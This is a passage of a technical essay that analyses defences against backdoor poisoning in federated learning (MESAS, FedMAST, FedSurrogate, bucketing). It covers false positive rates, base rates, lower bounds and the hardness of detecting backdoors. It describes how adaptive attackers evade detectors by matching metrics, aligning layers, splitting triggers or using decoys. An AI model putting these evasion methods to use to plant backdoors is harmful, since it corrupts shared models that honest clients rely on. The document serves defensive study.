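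M-Krum's result in round one shows another weakness of the measure. A model that gives the same answer to every picture gets 10% of a balanced ten-class test right. M-Krum's model scored 10.05% on the main task and 99.96% on the backdoor, so it probably put almost every picture in the attacker's class, with or without the trigger. Testing the same pictures without the trigger would show how much difference the trigger makes. If a model assigns 80% of them to the attacker's class with the trigger and 75% without it, the trigger adds only 5 points. Subramanian and colleagues make a related correction by leaving out test pictures that truly belong to the attacker's class.

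The number of honest clients MESAS excluded in these tests is unknown. It probably dropped some after 50 rounds, as noted earlier, and with 100 clients its backdoor accuracy was 13 points below the honest average, which suggests that it dropped some in that test too. To see the effect over time, Krauß and Dmitrienko also ran the defences through 100 consecutive rounds, and MESAS kept both accuracies close to those of a run without attackers. But this 100-round test used their default IID data, where excluding a client does the least harm.

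### Huang and colleagues across degrees of skew

Huang and colleagues trained for much longer, up to 1,500 rounds, and varied the Dirichlet parameter. They used the edge-case PGD attack, with mislabelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes. Their joint score kept backdoor accuracy low at every degree of skew they tried, though main-task accuracy dipped slightly at 0.2, a strongly skewed setting. At their standard value of 0.5, backdoor accuracy was 3.06% and main-task accuracy was 86.86%, compared with 55.10% and 87.14% without a defence.

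They conclude that the defence is invariant to the degree of skew. This fairly describes the two accuracies they report, but the method also removes a fixed share of clients in every round. In this experiment, the server draws ten of 200 clients per round, and an attacker takes part once every ten rounds. The method worked best in their tests when it kept 30% of clients, or three out of ten. Over ten rounds, the server then receives 99 honest updates and one malicious one, and removes 70 of them. Even if it always catches the attacker, it removes 69 honest updates, a false positive rate of 70%. If it keeps 70% of clients, which also held backdoor accuracy low in their tests, the rate is still 29%.

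Main-task accuracy hardly drops, probably because other clients hold similar pictures and there are many rounds. Each client takes part about 75 times and would have about 23 updates accepted if the exclusions were spread evenly. If the exclusions fall mostly on the same clients, some may never contribute, and the overall accuracy wouldn't necessarily show it.

The method also reduced backdoor accuracy on three other datasets. Accuracy fell from 36.22% to 4.59% on the larger image dataset CINIC-10, from 89.17% to 5.83% on tweets, and from 61.36% to zero on loan records. The loan data could have been the most realistic test, because Huang and colleagues say that each client is a US state. However, their settings for that dataset list 100 clients and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9, and there are only 50 states, so it is unclear whether the clients had the skew of real states or simulated skew.

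### The same honest clients, again and again

In 2026, Subramanian and colleagues published the error rates that the older papers mostly lack. They tested FedMAST on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which the server draws ten per round for 200 rounds. The Dirichlet parameter was 0.9, so the skew was mild. FedMAST also started with statistics from 50 rounds without attacks, a record that a new federation wouldn't have. The table gives the rates at which it accepted malicious updates and rejected honest ones:

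| What the attackers do | Attackers per round | False negatives (%) | False positives (%) | Attack rounds without any error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise distance from normal updates | 1 | 3.50 | 16.28 | 21.00 |
| Change parameters that honest clients rarely change | 1 | 0.00 | 10.44 | 32.50 |
| Change only the layers the backdoor needs | 1 | 0.00 | 15.44 | 18.00 |
| Align each layer with honest updates | 3 | 7.73 | 23.75 | 9.39 |
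| Split the trigger among four clients | 4 | 0.00 | 4.23 | 98.86 |
| Combine backdoored models with decoys | 3 | 0.00 | 9.82 | 58.48 |

Backdoor accuracy stayed between 0.9% and 2.7% in every row, and main-task accuracy between 94% and 96%. These figures don't show whether a detector rejects 4% or 24% of honest updates.

The older detectors did worse in the same simulation. Against the layer-by-layer alignment attack, AlignIns rejected 65% of honest updates but only 46% of malicious ones, which is worse than rejecting updates at random. FLAME, which combines clustering with clipping and noise, rejected 26% of honest updates and 50% of malicious ones.

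The row with the split trigger also shows why rounds without an attack matter. This attack begins only after all four attackers have appeared once, and the published percentages imply about 24 rounds before the attack and 176 during it. A false positive rate of 4.23% over the whole run means that about 55 honest updates were rejected. Only two attack rounds contained an error, and each round had six honest clients, so at most 12 of those rejections happened during the attack. The other 43 or more happened before it, when the server received about 240 updates, all of them honest. FedMAST's false positive rate in this run was therefore at least 18% before the attack, much higher than during it.

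False positives were also concentrated in a few clients. Across the six experiments, five of the 100 data partitions (each holding one simulated client's data) accounted for 6.5% of honest updates but 33.2% of wrongful rejections. FedMAST rejected 69.2% of the honest updates from these five partitions, compared with 13.5% of honest updates overall. The rate for the other partitions works out to about 9.6%.

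Chance alone would produce some of this gap, because these five clients were the worst of 100. But each appeared roughly 125 times. If every honest update had the same independent 13.5% risk, hardly any client with that many appearances would exceed 25%, so chance can't explain a rate of 69.2%.

A more lopsided class mix doesn't seem to explain it either. In a run against the alignment attack with a parameter of 0.3, FedMAST rejected the five worst-affected clients 83.0% of the time and the rest 19.0%. The largest class made up 43.3% of the data in those five, slightly less than the average of 45.9%, and their labels were spread about as evenly as everyone else's. Which classes they hold may still matter, since neither measure covers that. Training settings may also be a cause. Honest clients draw their own learning rates and train for one, two or three passes, so some take much larger steps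 than others. If a client keeps the same settings throughout, its updates could look odd in every round regardless of its data.

Stronger skew raised the false positive rate against the alignment attack only moderately. The rate ranged from 24.4% to 29.4% with parameters of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, compared with 23.8% at 0.9. In each of these runs, FedMAST rejected the five worst-affected clients between 82% and 93% of the time.

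The model's accuracy barely fell despite these exclusions. In the run at 0.3, main-task accuracy was 95.74% before the attack and 95.26% in the final round. The model had little left to learn when the attack began in round 20, so the small drop is weak evidence that the rejected clients' data were unnecessary. Subramanian and colleagues list the concentration of errors as a limitation and suggest calibrating the detector for each client.

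FedSurrogate was designed to flag fewer honest clients by mistake. Abacha and colleagues report false positive rates below 10% and backdoor accuracy below 2.1% on four datasets and against three types of attack. The closest baseline that stopped the backdoor about as well wrongly flagged 31% to 32% of honest clients. In a round with sixteen honest clients, FedSurrogate would wrongly flag fewer than two and the baseline about five.

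These figures don't show that FedSurrogate is better than FedMAST, because the two papers use different attacks, numbers of attackers and degrees of skew. FedMAST's false positive rate alone varied more than fivefold between attacks. FedSurrogate's overall rate also doesn't show whether its errors fall on the same few clients. A rate below 10% could mean that every honest client is wrongly flagged occasionally, or that one honest client in eleven is flagged in every round.

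### When attackers are rare

The experiments contain far more attackers than most operators would expect to face. Even a single attacker among ten is 10%. Suppose instead that 1% of updates are malicious. A detector catches 95% of them and has the false positive rate that Subramanian and colleagues found overall, 13.5%. Out of 10,000 updates, 100 are malicious and 9,900 are honest, so the detector raises

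$$0.95 \times 100 = 95 \ \text{correct flags}, \qquad 0.135 \times 9{,}900 \approx 1{,}337 \ \text{wrong ones}.$$

Only 95 of 1,432 flags are right, or about 7%. The same detector looks very different in a federation with more attackers:

| Malicious updates | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 45% | 85% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 1% | 7% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% |

A test with nine attackers among twenty clients therefore says little about how far to trust a flag in a quiet federation.

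The probability that a flag is correct also depends on the client. Suppose each client has a 1% chance of being malicious, and the detector catches malicious clients 95% of the time. For one of the five partitions that FedMAST rejected 69.2% of the time, a flag would be correct only about 1.4% of the time. For a client with the usual rejection rate of 9.6%, it would be correct about 9% of the time. If a client has a long record of flags, its next flag may therefore deserve less weight, unless the server has other evidence against it.

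If 1% of updates are malicious, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.96% for half the flags to be right. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even 1% would take about 300 independent verdicts on honest clients, all correct. A round with nine attackers among twenty clients provides eleven verdicts on honest clients. Repeating the round with the same clients adds little, since errors tend to recur on the same ones, so the test needs around 300 different honest clients.

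None of this evidence comes from a deployed federation. Krauß and Dmitrienko, for instance, ran all their clients one after another on a single server. The 1% figure is an assumption, and these studies give no estimate of how common attackers are in practice. An operator could gather better evidence by running a detector for some months without acting on its flags, then investigating a random sample of flagged and unflagged clients. If 7% of flags were right, 100 flagged clients would include about seven attackers. The operator could learn from the rest what kinds of honest data the detector mistakes for an attack.

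## Attackers who imitate honest clients, and the limits of any test

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and shapes its update to look normal. A detector that catches careless attackers may miss an adaptive one, so some designers have tested their own detectors by attacking them. Their results show how hard imitation has been so far, but not what a better attacker would achieve. As the harbour camera example showed, no test on updates can tell an attacker from an honest client if both send exactly the same update.

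### Why several metrics are harder to satisfy than one

In the four-parameter example, suppose client A, who changed all four weights by 0.1, is a typical honest client, and client B, who raised a single weight by 0.2, is an attacker. B's update has a normal length, but its MAX is twice A's. If B halves its change, its MAX becomes normal, but its length drops to 0.1, which is abnormal because it is half of A's. The backdoor also becomes weaker, since a bright corner now adds only half as much to the ship score.

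Krauß and Dmitrienko call the conflict between a strong backdoor and an inconspicuous update the adversarial dilemma, and they chose their six metrics to make it more severe. One of these, COUNT, is the number of weights that increased, and it is especially hard for an attacker to control. Training works by following slopes, and a slight change to a weight usually doesn't change COUNT, so there is no slope to follow. An attacker therefore can't train a model towards a target COUNT in the usual way, but other methods might work.

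FedMAST provides evidence that different measurements detect different attacks. Subramanian and colleagues counted how many malicious updates each FedMAST score would flag on its own. When attackers aligned each layer with honest updates, the three main scores each flagged less than 2% of the malicious updates, while the running spectral score flagged 89%. When attackers combined backdoored models with decoys, the three main scores flagged every malicious update and the spectral score flagged none. Without the spectral score, FedMAST caught only 30% of the attackers who used alignment, down from nearly 100%, and backdoor accuracy rose from about 1% to 24%.

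The dilemma constrains the attacker less when honest clients differ more from one another. If honest updates in the small example ranged in length from 0.1 to 0.3, B's halved update would pass on EUCL as well as on MAX. Inter-client skew widens the honest range on many metrics at once, giving the attacker more room on each.

The metrics also leave most of the model unconstrained, since even 378 values per client place only 378 conditions on about eleven million parameters. A vast number of models could satisfy all of these conditions. The attacker needs one that also contains the backdoor and still performs the main task, but counting conditions doesn't show whether such a model exists or whether an attacker can find it.

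### Designers who attacked their own detectors

Krauß and Dmitrienko tried to get poisoned updates past MESAS. They matched honest values on COS, EUCL, MIN and MAX, the four metrics on which most backdoors first appeared, but the attack then showed up in VAR and COUNT. In a few experiments they also matched VAR, which greatly reduced main-task accuracy, but they never matched COUNT as well. They conclude that MESAS withstands a strong adaptive attacker.

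That conclusion rests on one team's failure to find an attack, which shows only that the methods they tried didn't work. A single successful attack would refute the conclusion. The team matched four metrics at once only after improving an older technique that had failed to match several. They also tried a method from optimisation research, which produced broken models. If they had stopped after either failure, they might have concluded that even four metrics were impossible to match.

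Krauß and Dmitrienko don't report how many attempts they made. Even twenty independent failures would be compatible with a one-in-seven chance that the next attempt succeeds, and an outside attacker may try approaches the designers never considered. They also say that someone may find a better method. In 2024 the same research group reported attackers who met several metric constraints at once.

The loss of main-task accuracy also does little to expose the attacker. MESAS has no test data, so it doesn't measure accuracy. A server that did measure it would learn little under inter-client skew, where even honest local models classify only about a third of the images correctly. The loss still hurts the attacker if it carries over to the global model, because users may notice.

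Subramanian and colleagues built an attack specifically against FedMAST and ran it on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among the ten clients in each round. These are the results over the last 100 rounds, except for the final column, which covers the whole attack:

| Defence | Main-task accuracy (%) | Backdoor accuracy (%) | Malicious updates accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 85.72 | 99.76 | 100.00 |
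| M-Krum | 80.33 | 99.77 | 56.17 |
| AlignIns | 82.09 | 98.70 | 42.17 |
| FLAME | 90.43 | 26.23 | 40.62 |
| FedMAST | 94.77 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

FedMAST caught every malicious update, but it also rejected 14.65% of the honest ones. The published percentages imply 171 rounds with an attacker, so FedMAST correctly rejected 171 updates and wrongly rejected about 268 over the whole run. Only 21% of the attacked rounds were free of errors.

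This was a weak test of FedMAST, because the attacker hardly hid from it. Each of the three main scores alone flagged at least 99.8% of the malicious updates. An attack built against a particular detector should be harder for it to catch than one built for other purposes, but this attack was easier to catch than the alignment attack, which other researchers had designed without FedMAST in mind and which got 7.7% of its updates accepted. Subramanian and colleagues leave attackers who optimise directly against the running spectral score to future work.

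### Two worlds with the same updates

Experiments like these can't rule out a better imitator, so it is worth asking what would happen if imitation were perfect. Suppose that a share $d$ of the clients send updates with mean $B$ and the rest send updates with mean $A$. (Here $d$ is a share of clients, not the number of parameters.) The server doesn't know which of two worlds it is in:

- In the first world, the clients who send $B$ are malicious, and the right average is $A$.
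- In the second, they are honest clients with unusual data, and the right average is $(1-d)A + dB$.

The two right answers are $d\,\lvert B-A\rvert$ apart. The server receives the same updates in both worlds, so any fixed rule gives the same output $x$ in both. The distances from $x$ to the two right answers must add up to at least the distance between them:

$$\lvert x - A\rvert + \lvert x - (1-d)A - dB\rvert \;\ge\; d\,\lvert B-A\rvert .$$

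At least one of the two errors is therefore half of $d\,\lvert B-A\rvert$ or more. Letting the server randomize its decision doesn't help, because the same inequality holds for the average errors.

Take $d = 0.2$, $A = 0$ and $B = 1$. The right answer is 0 if the unusual clients are malicious and 0.2 if they are honest. If every client sends exactly its group's mean, the rules described earlier perform as follows:

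| Treatment of the unusual clients | Output | Error if they are malicious | Error if they are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude them, or take the median of all clients | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Weight of 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Weight of 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Plain average | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A weight of about 0.44 minimizes the larger error, which is still 0.1. The majority assumption doesn't help, since it holds in both worlds. More rounds, metrics or computing power don't help either, as long as the two worlds keep producing the same updates. The server could use the frequency of attackers to decide which error to risk, but it can't infer that frequency from the updates.

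By the same reasoning, a test is equally likely to flag the unusual clients in both worlds, so if it catches them 95% of the time when they are malicious, it also flags them 95% of the time when they are honest. The nine children's hospitals and nine attackers with identical values were an example.

### Lower bounds for robust learning

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this argument into a theorem about training. Let $f_i$ be the loss of client $i$ and $f$ the average loss of the honest clients. The theorem assumes a limit on how much the honest clients' gradients differ:

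$$\text{average over honest clients of } \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; \zeta^2 .$$

For any training algorithm, there is then a set of clients, of whom at most a share $d$ are malicious, for which the final model satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac14\, d\,\zeta^2 .$$

The gradient is zero at the best model, so training never gets all the way there, however long it runs.

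The proof needs only one parameter. With the numbers above, 80% of the clients have the loss $x^2/2$, which is lowest at 0. The other 20% have, or pretend to have, the loss $x^2/2 - x$, which is lowest at 1. If these clients are honest, the average loss is lowest at 0.2. If they are malicious, the server should ignore them and choose 0. The best compromise is 0.1, where the squared gradient is 0.01 in both cases. Here $\zeta^2 = 0.2$, so the formula also gives 0.01.

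The algorithm in this theorem has access to the clients' whole loss functions, which is much more than metrics or probes can provide.

Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that a suitable robust average can reach an error of the same order, $d\,\zeta^2$. Better algorithms can therefore improve the constant but not how the error grows with the share of attackers and the differences between clients. Karimireddy and colleagues reach this error with bucketing, which averages the updates in random groups before applying a rule such as the median. The group averages resemble one another more than the individual updates do.

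They show why this matters with twenty clients and no attackers at all. The task was to recognise handwritten digits, some classes were much rarer than others, and the clients' data differed. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Rule | Without bucketing | With buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.36 | 95.59 |
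| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Without bucketing, the robust rules treated unusual clients as malicious, although every client was honest. Karimireddy and colleagues say that accuracy below 90% here means learning only the two or three most common classes. A model can score 80% that way only if the test pictures are also unevenly spread across classes, so the overall accuracy didn't show that most classes had been lost.

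Bucketing can increase the attackers' share. If four of twenty clients are malicious, they can end up in four of the ten buckets, which doubles their share from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out this worst case and adds that bucketing isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences between clients in any given round, even without attackers. In the paper's experiments, its proposed alternative estimated the true average more accurately, but the lower bound applies to that method too.

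The theorem has less force for practical backdoors than it may seem. It shows only that some difficult federation exists. It also bounds the error on the main task, and a model within the bound may or may not have a backdoor. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with overall accuracy and describe targeted backdoors as an open problem. Because the bound concerns an average, it doesn't show how much an excluded clinic's patients lose.

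The bound disappears if the honest clients' differences shrink to nothing as training ends. Karimireddy and colleagues prove this under the assumption

$$\text{average over honest clients of } \lVert \nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\lVert \nabla f(x)\rVert^2, \qquad b^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,d},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the robust average. All honest clients then share a best model, which is plausible when the model is large enough to fit everyone's data. Attackers who keep pulling away from that model stand out more and more.

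However, the condition on $b$ is much stricter than requiring clients to share a best model. With $d = 0.2$ and $c = 1$, it limits the typical difference between an honest gradient and the average gradient to 29% of the average's length. The constant proved for the geometric median is at least 16, which lowers the limit to about 7%. A client whose data contains only cars and a few aeroplanes is unlikely to meet either limit. A model large enough to fit everyone's data may also have room for a backdoor alongside the main task, so avoiding the lower bound this way does not rule out backdoors.

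### How hard it is to find a backdoor in a model

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) ask whether anyone can detect a backdoor in a finished model.

Wang and colleagues' main hardness result is that a defender who has a neural network $f$ and a function $g$ that gives the correct answer to every input faces an NP-hard problem in deciding whether the two differ anywhere. This means that no known method solves every case quickly. The proof translates 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a question about networks. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, each involving three of them, and the task is to decide whether some assignment meets all the conditions. One can build a network that differs from $g$ only on inputs that encode such an assignment, so a fast, general backdoor checker would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Trying every assignment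 is impractical beyond small cases, since thirty variables already allow about a billion.

The theorem concerns the hardest cases, and it doesn't show that networks trained on pictures or scans are among them. Its definition of a backdoor is also very broad, because any input on which $f$ and $g$ differ counts as one. Every classifier that makes mistakes has a backdoor in this sense, so the answer for a real model is nearly always yes, which is of little use to a defender who wants to know whether someone planted a particular mistake. A server in federated learning can also compare an update with the previous global model and nineteen other updates, but it lacks the perfect labelling function that the defender has in the theorem.

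A second result states that a backdoor can occupy such a small region of the input space that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find it. The proof assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over all combinations of pixel values. The proof sketch in the main text mistakenly places the backdoor on inputs whose average value is at least one half, which by symmetry make up half of all inputs. Raising the threshold to three quarters fixes the error. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the chance that random noise reaches such an average is below $10^{-166}$.

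That explains why feeding random noise to a model is unlikely to set off a trigger. But ordinary photographs can fall in a region that noise never reaches. A photograph of a snowfield, for example, may well have an average brightness above three quarters.

Wang and colleagues also link backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model answers wrongly. They prove that if such alterations exist for a set of rare inputs, a limited change to one layer's weights can make the model give the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs without changing its answers on ordinary data. Ruling out every such backdoor is therefore at least as hard as ruling out adversarial examples, which they call a major open problem.

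The theorem applies to fully connected networks and requires the layer's outputs for all the examples, ordinary and rare, to be linearly independent. A layer can't have more independent outputs than it has neurons. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 neurons, too few for the 51,200 examples held by twenty clients with 2,560 pictures each. The theorem also shows only that a backdoored model exists, not that the update leading to it would look honest.

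### When the label itself is in dispute

Perfect imitation is easiest to picture with backdoors that need no artificial trigger. Wang and colleagues study such backdoors, using inputs that are genuine but rare. In one of their tests, the attacker labels handwritten 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s. The global model then misreads 7s in this style but reads everyone else's digits correctly.

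Now suppose a parish archive with the same pictures joins the same federation. Its volunteers also label them as 1s, because in much European handwriting a 1 has a long upstroke and looks like a 7 without a crossbar. If the archive and the attacker run the same training on these pictures and labels, with the same random choices, they send the same update.

Whether the archive's labels are wrong depends on what the priest meant to write. A historian could check a date against another entry in the register, but the server can't determine the answer from the update. If the digits really are 1s, the archive's update corrects the global model, and excluding it makes the model worse. If they are 7s, the archive has made an honest mistake that does the same damage as the attack. Protecting the model therefore requires knowing the right label, and banning attackers also requires knowing the client's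 intention. Hospitals that apply different diagnostic criteria to the same scan would present the same problem.

Disputes like this also undermine the assumption that removed the lower bound, because no model, however large, can satisfy two honest clients who label the same picture differently.

A detector may exclude honest clients because they have rare pictures, even when they label those pictures correctly. Wang and colleagues divided photographs of Southwest Airlines planes between an attacker, who labelled them as trucks, and ten honest clients, who labelled them as aeroplanes. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. M-Krum occasionally accepted one, but only when several honest clients with these photographs took part in the same round.

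In a second experiment, one of 90 clients had 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of another airline's planes. Krum rejected that client, and the global model did poorly on those planes. This result is weaker evidence, because Krum keeps only one update per round. Even random selection would have had a 57% chance of never selecting a given client during the 50 rounds of the attack.

Excluding these honest clients can also help the attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor weakened as honest clients held more of the rare pictures with correct labels, apparently because their training undid the attacker's. The backdoor remained fairly strong even when honest clients held half of these pictures. If a filter removes every honest client with pictures of Southwest planes but occasionally lets the attacker through, it removes the clients best able to weaken the backdoor.

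### Attacks that imitate imperfectly

A defender can reply that real attacks seldom imitate an honest client perfectly. The two-worlds argument matters only if an honest client could plausibly have sent the same update. An archive might read old 7s as 1s, but no honest client is likely to have 256 pictures with the same bright square in the corner, all with the same label. An attacker who copies an ordinary client exactly contributes no backdoor. MESAS's strong results under inter-client skew, and FedMAST's against most of the attackers it was tested on, show that many backdoors leave a detectable difference.

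How much a difference helps depends on its size. Let $\tau$ be the largest gap between the probabilities that an honest client and an attacker give to any event that the server could observe (the total variation distance). For any test,

$$\text{share of attackers caught} \;\le\; \text{false positive rate} + \tau .$$

If attackers imitate honest clients perfectly, $\tau = 0$, and the test catches attackers no more often than it flags honest clients. If $\tau = 0.3$ and the server accepts a false positive rate of 5%, it can catch at most 35% of attackers.

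Small differences between attackers and honest clients can become easier to detect over many rounds. Suppose honest values of some metric follow a normal distribution and an attacker's values average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. At a false positive rate of 5%, a test on one round catches the attacker about 7% of the time. If the values vary independently from round to round, a test on the average of 100 rounds catches the attacker about 64% of the time.

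That calculation assumes that all honest clients vary around the same centre, but under inter-client skew each client has its own. If the clinic's values average half a standard deviation above the other clients', the same test over 100 rounds flags it more than 99.9% of the time.
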